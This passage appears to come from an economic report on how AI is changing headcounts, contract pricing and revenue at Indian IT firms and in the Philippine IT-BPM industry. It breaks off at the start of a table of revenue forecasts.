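Press reports give two totals for the fall in headcount in FY26. The companies' quarterly changes add up to 6,981, while IANS's *Top IT firms' hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* gives 7,389. The difference of 408 is less than 0.03% of the workforce and may come from a restated figure at one company.

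Both totals obscure a difference between TCS and the other four companies. TCS's headcount fell by more than three times the net decline across all five, while the other four added about 16,500 people. At least a third of that increase came from Wipro's purchase of Harman's Digital Transformation Solutions business in December 2025, which transferred more than 5,600 existing employees to Wipro. Without the purchase, the five companies' combined headcount would have fallen by about 12,600.

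The rise in FY27 also depends on TCS. The five companies together added 16,055 people in the first half, up from 3,097 a year earlier. TCS went from losing 14,665 people to adding 13,537, while net hiring at the other four fell by 86%, from 17,762 to 2,518.

### Layoffs and net change at TCS

| Date | TCS staff | Change over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 607,979 | – |
| 30 June 2025 | 613,069 | +5,090 |
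| 30 September 2025 | 593,314 | −19,755 |
| 31 December 2025 | 582,163 | −11,151 |
| 31 March 2026 | 584,519 | +2,356 |
| 30 June 2026 | 593,798 | +9,279 |
| 30 September 2026 | 598,056 | +4,258 |

TCS announced about 12,000 layoffs in 2025, according to IANS. Business Standard puts the layoffs at nearly 20,000, but that is close to the net fall in headcount between July and September 2025, which also includes people who resigned. Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* reports a 1% workforce reduction for that quarter, or about 6,000 people. If those were the layoffs, the rest of the net fall, about 13,600 people, came from departures that TCS did not replace.

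TCS can shrink quickly without layoffs. Its attrition rate, the share of staff who leave in a year, was 13.3% in September 2026. At that rate, about 80,000 people leave each year, or 20,000 a quarter. If TCS stopped recruiting for three months, its headcount would fall by about as much as it did in the quarter of the layoffs.

TCS left its total headcount out of its results release that quarter. *TCS Puts AI at the Center of its Operating Model*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, called the omission unusual. The headcount figure of 593,314 came from other filings.

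Acquisitions have probably had little effect on TCS's totals so far. TCS bought two consultancies, Coastal Cloud and ListEngage, during FY26 (TCS 2026). It has also agreed to buy MHP, Porsche's consulting subsidiary, but the purchase still needed regulatory approval in November 2026, so the 598,056 employees do not include MHP's staff.

Infosys's headcount barely changed between March and June 2026, but it may have fallen if any staff gained through acquisitions are excluded. Its goodwill and other intangible assets rose from $1,576 million to $2,042 million in those months (Infosys, 2026). A rise of that size usually means that a company has bought other businesses.

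### More freshers and fewer experienced staff

TCS hired about 24,000 new graduates in the first half of FY27, but its headcount rose by only 13,537, so it had a net loss of about 10,500 experienced workers. Infosys hired 8,000 new graduates and its headcount rose by roughly 4,500, which implies a net loss of about 3,500 experienced workers.

This seems to contradict Raymond and Dillon's finding that companies with Copilot hired fewer junior engineers and about as many experienced ones, but TCS has also cut its fresher intake. It made 25,000 offers for FY27, compared with 40,000 to 42,000 hires a year previously. Infosys is aiming for 20,000 freshers, about the same as before, and Wipro hopes to match last year's 7,500 after hiring only 1,000 in the first half.

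Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were laying off more people than they replaced, particularly those with 5 to 12 years' experience. She said the affected areas were application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and the first two levels of technical support, where AI was reducing the need for routine work. Overall IT hiring had fallen by 3% in a year, while hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering had grown by about 16%. Her company has a commercial interest in a shortage of specialists, but language models can do the jobs she listed as affected with little help.

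Freshers' low pay is another reason to hire them. A supplier whose clients demand lower prices can reduce its average cost by replacing some engineers with freshers who use AI tools. A large fresher intake can therefore be a response to price cuts as well as a sign of demand.

V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, disagrees. He told Reuters that "the pyramid model is gone" because coding agents can do basic coding. But TCS and Infosys have not abandoned the pyramid yet, since they hired 32,000 new graduates between them in six months.

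TCS may find it hard to keep adding staff at this rate, because 24,000 of the 25,000 people it offered jobs for the year had already joined by September. In Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026), Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs warned against reading the September quarter as a revival in hiring, because most campus recruits start work between July and December.

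TCS's headcount has also grown faster than its revenue. Between the March and September quarters of 2026, its headcount rose 2.3%, while its quarterly revenue in dollars rose 0.3%, from $7,621 million to $7,642 million. Its chief financial officer, Samir Seksaria, said the company had invested in a larger "bench", the industry's term for employees not assigned to paying work. TCS also used more subcontractors, who are not included in its headcount.

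### How AI lowers prices at renewal

Clients usually renew IT contracts every few years, and that is when most of them ask for a share of the savings from AI. Suppose a client pays a supplier $5 million a year for the work of 100 people. Each person brings in $50,000, close to TCS's average of about $51,000, and costs the supplier $40,000, leaving a margin of 20%.

At renewal, the client demands a 20% price cut, which reduces the contract to $4 million. If the supplier kept all 100 people, it would make no profit. At the same pay and margin, it can afford 80. To regain its old revenue, it has to sell another $1 million of work, equal to 25% of the reduced contract. After a 40% cut, the supplier could afford 60 people and would need to sell new work equal to 67% of the reduced contract.

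The supplier can still gain if AI cuts its labour costs by more than the price falls. If 70 people can do the work and the client pays $4 million, the margin rises to 30%. Recovering the lost revenue does not always bring back all the jobs. If new AI projects bring in $80,000 per person, an additional $1 million supports only 12 or 13 people, compared with the 20 who left.

Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh (2026) interviewed executives and analysts across the industry for *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*, a Reuters report published in August. Sandeep Kalra, chief executive of the mid-sized supplier Persistent Systems, said clients wanted the same work faster and for 25% to 30% less. They also found that contracts were getting shorter and that some clients were using AI to take work back in-house.

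Clients demanded discounts long before language models, so AI explains only part of these cuts. The Japanese investment bank Nomura estimates that AI now saves clients 25% to 40%, compared with the 15% to 25% discount they usually got when renewing contracts before AI, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Prices have fallen most in application development, maintenance and infrastructure services.

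Nomura expects AI-related price cuts to reduce the sector's revenue by 3% to 4% in FY27. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If contracts last four years, a quarter of revenue comes up for renewal each year. Raising the discount from 20% to 32.5%, the midpoints of Nomura's two ranges, takes an additional 12.5% off that quarter, or about 3% off total revenue.

The drag could ease once suppliers have repriced most of their contracts. Nomura thinks the easing could begin within two or three quarters, and takes comments from TCS, Infosys and Cognizant as a sign that price cuts have stopped accelerating. The brokerage Kotak Neo found that more than half of TCS's 200 largest customers had finished renegotiating over AI, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026).

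However, another brokerage, Systematix, expects pressure on prices for traditional services to increase in the near to medium term, as webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026) reported in November. A second round of cuts is plausible because AI has kept improving. A client that agreed a price in 2025, based on what coding assistants could do then, has good reason to renegotiate now that agents can complete a day's work.

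*AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that some clients are renegotiating before renewal, seeking price cuts of 25% to 30%, more work for the same money, or a share of the productivity gains. Biswajit Maity, an analyst at Gartner, said such renegotiations were becoming more common but were not yet widespread. Most involve large companies that can measure how much labour AI saves. Contracts that charge for hours, people or support tickets are the easiest to challenge, because the client can see if it is paying for five engineers to do work that three could now do.

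### Payment by result

Suppliers are also changing what they charge for. K. Krithivasan, TCS's chief executive, told Reuters that payment now depends on outcome measures in about 80% of contracts in the company's segment for finance, human resources and other business services. An unnamed source said this was double the share in late 2023. The figure is a share of contracts in one segment, not of TCS's total revenue.

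HCLTech receives nothing for the first year of a deal with the German energy company E.ON, according to two people familiar with the agreement. From the second year, payment depends on efficiency gains and business results. HCLTech therefore covers its own staff costs for the first year and bears the loss if the savings do not appear.

Cognizant has its headquarters in the United States but most of its staff in India, and it competes with Indian IT companies for the same contracts. In February 2026, it agreed to share AI-related cost savings with the German lorry maker Daimler Truck, according to people familiar with the terms. If they split a $1 million saving equally, for example, Cognizant keeps $500,000 that a client paying by the hour would have expected to keep. Cognizant declined to discuss the deal but told Reuters that clients "now expect more value and measurable outcomes".

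A supplier that sells savings before achieving them could be left with a loss-making contract for years. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of Tech Mahindra, said some rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices on that basis, even though chips were becoming more expensive. He called this irrational and said his company had refused to do it. Infosys also said it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense. Chief executives do, however, have a reason to describe lost bids as prudence.

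The large companies are also losing work to smaller ones. In the April to June quarter of 2026, dollar revenue grew by 16% at Persistent and about a third at Coforge, both mid-sized suppliers, compared with 1% to 3% at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. Acquisitions may account for some of that difference. When AI does more of the work, a client has less reason to choose a supplier for the size of its workforce. Because work is moving to smaller suppliers, a fall in headcount at the largest five can overstate the industry's job losses.

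### Revenue and margins

Suppliers usually report growth in constant currency, converting both periods' revenue at the same exchange rates to remove the effect of currency movements. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs. The growth and margin figures below are for July to September 2026 and come from Dhruvaraj (2026), *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*.

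| Company | Revenue growth on a year earlier | Operating margin | Stated AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 2.8% | 24.0% | $3.1 billion, annualised |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% of revenue |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% | $219 million in the quarter ("advanced AI") |
| Wipro (IT services) | 0.6% | 16.5% | – |
| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% | – |

This is an improvement for TCS, whose revenue fell by 2.4% in constant currency in FY26. But Infosys has become less optimistic. In July it expected revenue to grow by 1.5% to 3% in FY27, and in October it lowered the range to 1% to 2%, according to *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026). Since revenue grew by 1.9% in the first half, the new range implies growth of roughly 0% to 2% in the second.

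The companies credit AI and cost control for their stable margins. A weaker rupee probably helped too. TCS's revenue rose 11% in rupees over the year to the September quarter but only 2.4% in dollars, which means a dollar was worth about 9% more rupees. Indian suppliers earn mainly in foreign currencies and pay most of their staff in rupees, so a weaker rupee lowers their wage bill relative to their revenue.

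For a hypothetical company with revenue of $100 and costs of $76, including $40 in rupees, that change in the exchange rate would raise the margin by about three percentage points. But TCS's margin fell from 25.2% to 24.0% over the same year. Lower prices, pay rises and the larger bench could all have contributed. A stable quarterly margin is therefore weak evidence that AI is saving a supplier much money.

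Lower prices also make productivity harder to measure. TCS's revenue grew by 2.8% over the year and its headcount by 0.8%, so revenue per employee rose by about 2%. But if AI reduced its prices by 3.5%, the midpoint of Nomura's estimated range for the sector, TCS delivered about 6.5% more work, or nearly 6% more per employee. Subcontractors may have done some of that extra work. Even a gain of nearly 6% per employee is far smaller than the savings clients demand on individual contracts.

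### Why "AI revenue" is hard to compare

TCS, Infosys and HCLTech each state their AI revenue differently. TCS reports $3.1 billion, which is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four, so it earned about $775 million in the quarter. Infosys reports 10.5% of its revenue, or about $540 million. HCLTech reports the actual amount for the quarter, $219 million. TCS's AI revenue for the quarter was therefore about 3.5 times HCLTech's, although its published figure is 14 times as large.

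The companies also define AI revenue differently, because accounting standards do not define it. HCLTech reports only what it calls "advanced AI". In January 2026, TCS (2026) reported annualised "AI services revenue" of $1.8 billion. Three months later, it reported $2.3 billion under the broader label "AI revenue". If the definition changed with the label, some of the 28% rise came from the new definition rather than from growth.

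A supplier can also raise its AI revenue without selling anything extra. Suppose a client renews a $10 million maintenance contract for $8 million, and AI agents now do part of the work. If the supplier classifies the new contract as AI, its AI revenue rises by $8 million while its total revenue falls by $2 million.

The reported figures are consistent with this sort of replacement. Between the June and September quarters, Infosys's AI revenue rose by about $123 million but its total revenue rose by only $63 million, so its other revenue fell by about $60 million, or 1.3%. The same calculation for TCS gives a fall of about $107 million, or 1.5%. The published totals don't show whether clients bought less traditional work, clients paid less for it, or the companies relabelled existing contracts.

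Infosys won a seven-year contract worth more than $2 billion, and expects this new work to add over one percentage point to its growth next year. TCS plans to turn 1% to 1.5% of its staff into engineers who work inside clients' businesses to deploy AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *TCS bets on 8,900 AI deployment engineers*, calculates that this would be about 5,900 to 8,900 people. Most would be existing employees in new roles, so the plan could protect jobs but would add few.

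### Work that moves to and from GCCs

Nasscom estimated that India's technology sector added about 135,000 jobs in FY26, a rise of 2.3%, according to IANS, even though the five largest suppliers lost about 7,000 people. Other employers, including multinationals' GCCs, smaller suppliers and software companies, must therefore have added roughly 142,000. This figure gives only a rough idea of how much hiring moved to GCCs, because it does not separate them from the other employers and the five companies also employ people outside India.

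Clients that have their own engineers in India, at global capability centres (GCCs), are harder to keep as customers. With AI, a GCC may be able to take over a supplier's whole contract and hire fewer people than the supplier employed on it.

Suppliers have responded by selling services to the GCCs. TCS (2026) set up a business unit in the June quarter to help clients build new GCCs and reorganise existing ones. Some multinationals are also selling their centres to IT suppliers to recover the money they invested, and Nomura expects more of these sales over the next 12 to 24 months. In October 2026, TCS announced that Best Buy, an American retailer, would transfer its Indian centre to TCS.

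Such transfers will make future headcounts harder to interpret. If a multinational sells a centre with 1,000 employees to a supplier, the supplier's headcount rises by 1,000 even though nobody has been hired. Job losses could even follow the sale if the supplier promised the multinational lower costs.

### AI or weak demand

AI lowers the price of existing work, while weak demand leads clients to postpone new projects. Suppliers do not publish separate figures for the two effects, and both reduce income from small projects, according to Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026). Large contracts can hide this weakness because companies announce their full multi-year value, and some are renewals. Infosys's $5.2 billion of large deals in the September quarter included a $1 billion renewal.

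Executives have reasons to blame the economy for slow growth, which suggests that sales will recover, and to credit AI for higher margins, which makes the company look modern. In TCS's *Transcript of the Q2 2025-26 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), which covers the quarter in which its workforce shrank by almost 20,000, Krithivasan cited "continued macro challenges". By August 2026, he acknowledged that AI was reducing revenue but said new work had made up for it so far. HCLTech likewise said it could offset what it calls AI-related deflation.

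Analysts and advisers also have interests. Jimit Arora, who runs the research and advisory firm Everest Group, described "a desperate market for the service providers". Firms like his can sell more advice when clients think the market is changing. Brokers earn money when investors trade shares, and they need access to the companies' managers. Brokers can also welcome cost cuts. JM Financial raised its forecasts of TCS's margin mainly because of lower staff costs, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*.

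Ramamoorthy sees no material evidence that AI has changed how these companies operate, earn money or employ people. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, agrees in part. He believes AI has reduced prices for traditional work but points out that headcount and revenue are still growing at similar rates, as they did before AI. The renegotiated contracts are strong evidence of lower prices, but the evidence that AI has already reduced headcount is weaker. Of the five companies, only TCS had a large fall in headcount in FY26, and it has since been hiring again. Wipro's headcount dropped sharply in the September quarter of 2026, but one quarter's fall is not enough to identify AI as the cause.

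Investors have been much more pessimistic than the companies. Reuters reported that by August 2026, the Nifty IT index of ten Indian technology companies had fallen by a fifth since the start of the year, reducing their market value by $73 billion. TCS's shares had fallen by 35.7% by 8 October, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026).

Share prices reflect expected profits many years ahead, so they can fall long before a company's results do. TCS's profit for the September quarter was 7.6% higher than a year earlier in rupees, though slightly lower in dollars. Its headcount rose in each of the first three quarters of 2026, while its shares lost more than a third of their value.

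## What employment and export figures show in the Philippines

Multinationals such as Concentrix, Teleperformance and TaskUs run many of the contact centres in the Philippines, but their headcounts cover staff worldwide. Most of the evidence on Philippine jobs therefore comes from national totals. By the industry's own count, employment grew in 2025, but only about half as fast as in the previous three years.

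### The industry's count

IBPAP counted 1.89 million people employed in IT-BPM in 2025. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026) gives a figure of 1.82 million for 2024, so the sector added roughly 70,000 jobs. Published growth rates for the year range from 3.7% to 4.4%, probably because of rounding. A rise from 1.82 million to 1.89 million is 3.8%, but rounding 1.89 million up to 1.9 million makes it 4.4%.

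Contact centres and other business process services added most of these jobs. Their own association counted 1.68 million workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million, according to Quiambao's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026). The association expects about 1.73 million in 2026. Industry leaders credited AI with part of the growth, but the employment totals alone cannot show whether AI contributed.

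IBPAP (2026) published its latest outlook in July without explaining how it counts workers. As an employers' association, IBPAP can ask its members for their headcounts, but it presumably has to estimate headcounts at other companies.

### Official figures

The Philippine Statistics Authority, a government agency, counted 849,058 IT-BPM workers in its *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry*. That is 59% of the industry's figure of 1.44 million (Manila Bulletin, 2022). The survey's revenue total of 848 billion pesos, or about $17 billion, was a similar fraction of the $29 billion or more that the industry reported for 2021.

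Because revenue and employment differ by about the same proportion, the two counts probably cover different companies, as U and colleagues suggest. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2019 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* defines IT-BPM as selected industries within the information and communication sector and the administrative and support services sector. A foreign bank's support centre in Manila could be classified under finance and so be missing from the survey's total.

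The business survey's export figures are also doubtful. In 2021 it recorded only 37% of IT-BPM revenue as coming from transactions abroad, which seems too low for an industry that works mainly for foreign clients. Some companies may bill a foreign client's local affiliate rather than the client itself.

The central bank's balance of payments measures exports more directly. Daily Guardian's *Philippine BOP swings to deficit in 2025* (2026) lists BPO receipts among the gains in 2025. The central bank attributed strong BPO exports to firm global demand for outsourcing (Daily Tribune, 2026). Both reports support the direction of the industry's figures but don't confirm their size.

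The labour-force survey, which interviews households, seems to show the opposite. tfa.ph's *Unemployment edges down but underemployment climbs in September* reports that administrative and support services lost about 356,000 jobs in the year to September 2025. This group includes call centres, but also security guards, cleaners and staffing agencies. It is implausible that BPO suffered the whole loss, because it would have shed almost a fifth of its workforce while its exports were growing.

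Household surveys are also imprecise about single industries. Romero-Alcazar reported in *Philippines Unemployment Rate Rises to 5.4% as 900,000 More Filipinos Jobless* (2026) that construction gained 514,000 jobs in the same twelve months and lost 271,000 in the next twelve. Information and communication, which includes programming, lost 105,000 jobs in the year to September 2026. This is a warning sign for the smaller, IT side of the industry, but that category also includes telecoms and media, and the figure could be as unreliable as the one for construction.

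### Revenue and jobs

Ammachchi (2026) argues in *The Philippine Paradox* that revenue is now growing faster than employment because suppliers use more automation and clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours. This claim can be checked against the industry's figures and forecasts.

| Year | Revenue (US$ billion) | Workers (million) | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 38 | 1.82 | $20,900 |
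| 2025 | 40.3 | 1.89 | $21,300 |
| 2026, forecast | 42.3 | 1.96 | $21,600 |
| 2027, forecast | 45.3 | 1.99 | $22,800 |
| 2028, slower growth | 43.3 | 1.85 | $23,400 |
| 2028, faster growth | 50.5 | 2.14 | $23,600 |
| 2028, original target from 2022 | 59 | 2.50 | $23,600 |

The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 come from *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026). The last column shows revenue per worker.

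Revenue per worker rose by only about 2% in 2025, less than American inflation that year. A supplier that raised its prices in line with that inflation would have had a larger increase without any automation. The gap between revenue and job growth has not widened steadily either. Ammachchi reports that revenue grew by 9.2% and employment by 8.2% in 2023. The gap was smaller in 2025, when the rates were 5% and 4.4%.

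The industry's roadmap of September 2022, published two months before ChatGPT was released, already projected that revenue would grow faster than jobs, at 10.4% a year compared with 8.5%. The gap widens sharply only in the forecast for 2027, which has revenue rising by 7% and employment by 1.5%.

The slowdown in hiring is more striking. Employment grew by about 8% a year from 2021 to 2024, then by 3.8% in 2025. But revenue growth slowed too. If suppliers had used AI to do the same work with fewer people while charging the same prices, only job growth would have slowed. A slowdown in both could reflect weaker demand or competition from other countries. It could also reflect AI, if clients automated work themselves or demanded a share of suppliers' savings from automation. National totals cannot separate these explanations.

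### The lower target for 2028

In July 2026, IBPAP replaced its target of 2.5 million workers by 2028 with a range of 1.85 million to 2.14 million. In the slower scenario, revenue grows by 7% between 2025 and 2028, but the industry loses about 40,000 jobs. In the faster one, it adds $10.2 billion in revenue and 250,000 jobs, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

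Writing in The Straits Times in November, the economist J.C. Punongbayan argued that the cut looks partly like a correction of an over-ambitious target. Starting from 1.9 million workers in 2025, the industry would have needed to grow by 9.6% a year to reach 2.5 million. The new best case requires about 4%:

(2.50 / 1.9)^(1/3) − 1 = 9.6%

(2.14 / 1.9)^(1/3) − 1 = 4.0%

The second rate is close to actual growth in 2025, so the new target mostly assumes that recent growth will continue.

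The industry's shorter-term plans support his argument. Even before the revision, the roadmap's target for 2026 was 1.97 million workers (Ayeng, 2026, *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast*), and the new forecast is 1.96 million. BusinessWorld's *IT-BPM industry still bullish on growth* describes the 2026 figures as matching the roadmap's baseline projection, which suggests that 2.5 million was always the optimistic case.

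But the old target looked realistic until recently. At the planned growth of 8.5% a year, employment would have risen from 1.44 million in 2021 to 1.84 million in 2024, and it reached 1.82 million. IBPAP had called the goal "clearly within reach" in its original roadmap. Employment fell well behind only in 2025, when the planned path required 2 million, so something changed that year even if the target was ambitious.

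Cruz reports that IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, cited not only AI but also changes in how clients buy, geopolitical uncertainty and competition from South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Vietnam, Colombia and Costa Rica. Clients were taking longer to decide on offshore investments. He linked the slower scenario to policies that could discourage investors, a shortage of skilled workers, poor infrastructure and the difficulty of doing business.

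The new outlook's best case is 14% below the 2022 target for both revenue and jobs, so revenue per worker is the same $23,600. The slower scenario has nearly the same figure. The targets therefore don't include an increase over the old plan in the value each worker produces, although Madrid presents the new outlook as such a shift, "from capacity to capability". The scenarios differ mainly in how much work the industry wins, and they don't show how many people AI would replace for a given amount of revenue.

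A wide gap between the scenarios also helps IBPAP argue for public support, because the association says the upper end of the range depends on action by government, schools and industry to develop skills.

### Slok's argument

On 23 August 2026, Apollo's Torsten Slok published a short argument that AI was not displacing offshore workers. Slok (2026) reasons that if AI were replacing office work on a large scale, job losses should appear first in India and the Philippines, where outsourcing is a large employer. But unemployment was near 6% in India and 5% in the Philippines, both well below 2021 levels.

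In an earlier post, he pointed out that call centre employment in the Philippines had risen every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million. He attributes this to the Jevons paradox, Rogelberg reports, with companies buying more contacts because each one is cheaper.

The employment figure is IBPAP's rounded-up total for all of IT-BPM, which includes more than call centres. The contact centre segment was also growing, so this difference in coverage matters less than the trend.

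The unemployment comparison is much weaker. In 2021 the pandemic was still keeping many Filipinos out of work, so a lower rate in 2026 mostly reflects the recovery. Unemployment rose from 4.1% in April 2025 to 5% in April 2026 (De Leon, 2026, *Jobless rate rises to 4-year high of 6% in July*). These data were available when Slok wrote that unemployment had continued to trend lower.

The July unemployment figure came out on 8 September, about two weeks after his post. The rate had risen from 4.9% in June to 6%, the highest since June 2022. It fell to 5.3% in August, compared with 3.9% a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Philippines' unemployment rate falls to 5.3 pct in August* (2026). In September it was 5.4%, up from 3.8% a year earlier.

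This rise is not evidence of displacement by AI either, because unemployment can rise without anyone losing a job when more people look for work. The number of employed Filipinos grew by 720,000 in the year to September, but the labour force grew by 1.63 million. In July, 63.6% of people aged 15 and over were working or looking for work, up from 60.7% a year earlier (Caratiquet, *Mixed labor survey results an opportunity to address challenges*, 2026).

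The national unemployment rate is too broad a measure to isolate job losses in IT-BPM, which accounts for about 3.8% of the 50.32 million Filipinos employed in September 2026. If the industry lost a tenth of its workforce, or 189,000 people, and none of them found other work, total employment would fall by 0.4% and the unemployment rate would rise by a little under 0.4 percentage points. The rate has changed by more than that in a single month. It fell by 0.7 points between January and February, according to the Department of Finance's *More Filipinos find jobs as unemployment declines to 5.1% in February 2026* (2026), and rose by 1.1 points between June and July.

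The test is even less sensitive in India, where the technology sector employs a smaller share of the workforce.

Losing a tenth of the industry would be easier to see in the trade figures. A tenth of the Philippine industry's revenue is $4 billion, while the country's overall balance-of-payments deficit in 2025 was $5.7 billion. Some of that revenue leaves the country as profits and payments for software, so the net loss of foreign currency would be less than $4 billion.

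### What growth can hide

Employment in the industry is better evidence of automation's effect than national unemployment. Its rise rules out a collapse by the end of 2025, but not displacement. Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times that companies can cut some positions while adding others, and that they might have hired more people without automation.

The net change in employment doesn't show how many jobs automation removed. For example, if new contracts created 120,000 jobs in 2025 and automation removed 50,000, employment would rise by 70,000, just as it would if new contracts created 70,000 jobs and automation removed none. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to compare similar processes or companies that adopted AI at different times, as Raymond and Dillon did for Copilot.

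The earlier growth rate of 8% is one possible benchmark. If employment had kept growing at that rate in 2025, the industry would have had nearly 80,000 more workers than it reported. Competition, cautious clients and the end of the post-pandemic expansion could each explain part of this shortfall, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to AI.

The timing also weakens the Jevons explanation, because most of the increase since 2016 came before suppliers could have used language models widely, and growth slowed as the tools spread. The paradox could still operate in particular services, such as support in languages that a company did not previously offer. Showing this would require data on prices and the number of contacts, which total employment figures do not include.

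The annual figures also predate many of the most capable AI agents. The contact centre association's figure of 1.73 million for 2026 is a projection, so it does not measure how employers responded to those agents that year.

### New sites and lost contracts

Company announcements mostly describe expansion. Concentrix expects to create 4,000 jobs at a new site in Quezon City, according to Ammachchi. Omega Healthcare is considering increasing its Philippine staff from 2,500 to 5,000 by the end of 2026, and HCLTech and Genpact have each opened a site. The number of applications in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment suggests that Teleperformance was also recruiting actively in 2025.

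These announcements are poor evidence of net growth. A company may staff a new site partly with people from an older one, and companies do not always create the jobs they plan. They also rarely announce layoffs in the Philippines, Ammachchi reports, because doing so can attract attention from regulators.

Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months, generally without pay, but does not end their employment. Employers often do this when a foreign client cancels or reduces a contract. Labour unions want a new law to restrict the practice.

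The American outsourcing company TTEC allegedly put at least 1,500 call centre workers on floating status at several sites, including Cebu and Iloilo. Dozens of former employees complained to the labour department, saying they lost their jobs after the telecoms company Verizon ended its contract. In late 2025, Wipro put about 400 employees in Cebu on floating status for alleged poor performance.

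Neither case is evidence of automation. Verizon could have given the work to another supplier, taken it back in-house or automated it, and workers can't tell which from the lost contract alone. The two groups make up about 0.1% of the industry's workforce, though there could be many unreported cases. Companies may also still count floating workers in their headcount because they remain formally employed. If IBPAP's total includes these workers, it might not show a fall in paid work for up to six months.

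### Entry-level jobs and harder calls

Reports from workers and employers suggest that beginners are the most vulnerable. David Sudolsky, chief executive of the outsourcing company Boldr, said that automating the simplest tasks, mainly in online retail, had made it harder to hire new people or replace some of those who left. He predicted in late 2024, in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat*, that the industry would no longer create hundreds of thousands of jobs for new graduates. His account fits the hiring studies, but it describes one company, and the industry has added tens of thousands of jobs since.

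Nationally, the share of young people in the labour force who had a job fell from 88.4% in September 2025 to 84.7% in September 2026, according to Romero-Alcazar. Youth unemployment therefore rose by 3.7 percentage points, more than twice as much as overall unemployment. Young people usually suffer most when jobs are scarce, and these figures cover shops, farms and building sites as well as contact centres. A count of first-time hires in IT-BPM would be far more informative.

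Mylene Cabalona, a call centre worker since 2010, leads the BPO Industry Employees' Network, a labour association. She told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that companies dismiss workers who miss a client's targets or whom the client considers unproductive, and that the industry has no unions to resist this. She also doubted that retraining alone would protect agents whose main skills are speaking and empathy, because building or supervising AI tools requires technical ability. Cabalona has reason to stress insecurity because she advocates for workers, and the industry association likewise has reason to stress growth.

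AI can also make the remaining jobs harder. Suppose an agent handles 50 contacts a day, of which 30 are password resets and other simple requests. If AI takes over those 30 and the company keeps the target at 50, the agent spends the whole day on billing disputes and angry customers. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, told Rogelberg that there is a limit to how many cases people can process, even with AI's help. Companies that ignore this limit may save less labour than they planned, because tired agents make mistakes and resign.

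The industry's figures may leave out some Filipinos who are already losing work to AI, because IBPAP counts full-time employees, not freelancers. The Manila Times (2026) describes Ethel de Borja, a freelance writer whose paid work dried up after her clients switched to AI. Betai and Chen found that freelance contracts fell sharply in developing countries, which suggests that her experience is not unusual.

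## Forecasts of large job losses and what they would cost

Employment in both countries was still rising in the latest annual figures, but some forecasters expect large losses later. Forecasts range from the near disappearance of outsourcing by 2030 to India having 10 million technology workers in 2031. Forecasters disagree mainly about how much labour AI will save and how much more work clients will buy.

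### India's official range

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), prepared with Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Nasscom, projects 6 million technology workers by 2031 in its bad case and 10 million in its good one, compared with 7.5 to 8 million in 2023. These figures include technology workers in other industries. Customer service, with 2 to 2.5 million workers, would shrink to 1.8 million or grow to 3.1 million.

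The good scenario adds 2 to 2.5 million jobs compared with 2023. The figure of up to 4 million new jobs in a foreword is the difference between the two scenarios.

The roadmap assumes that IT services revenue will grow by 3% to 9% a year, and the price charged per full-time worker by 5% to 8%. Headcount growth follows from the two rates:

headcount growth = (1 + revenue growth) / (1 + growth in price per worker) − 1

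If revenue grows by 3% a year and revenue per worker by 8%, headcount falls by 4.6% a year. If revenue grows by 9% and revenue per worker by 5%, headcount rises by 3.8% a year. Over six years, a workforce of 7.75 million would shrink to 5.8 million in the first case or grow to 9.7 million in the second, close to the published figures.

In FY26, revenue in India's technology sector grew by 6.1% and headcount by 2.3%, so revenue per worker rose by about 3.7%. That is less than the increase assumed in the roadmap, which helps explain why jobs were still growing. If revenue per worker had risen by 8% with the same revenue growth, headcount would have fallen by 1.8%.

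NITI Aayog says the outcome depends on whether India acts, and calls for a national programme of AI training. Training could help suppliers win new work, but foreign clients would still set their own budgets. The expert council for NITI Aayog's roadmap included executives from BCG, Infosys, Tech Mahindra and Teleperformance, which could benefit from such a programme.

### Revenue forecasts and their record

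Brokers and rating agencies mostly forecast revenue rather than jobs. The table's figures for the rating agency Crisil come from The Tribune's *Indian IT services growth to stay muted at 1-3% amid AI disruption*, and those for the broker Kotak come from *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026). The figures for CLSA, another broker, come from webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026), and those for Nomura come from webindia123's December report.

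| Forecaster | Date | Forecast for Indian IT services | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
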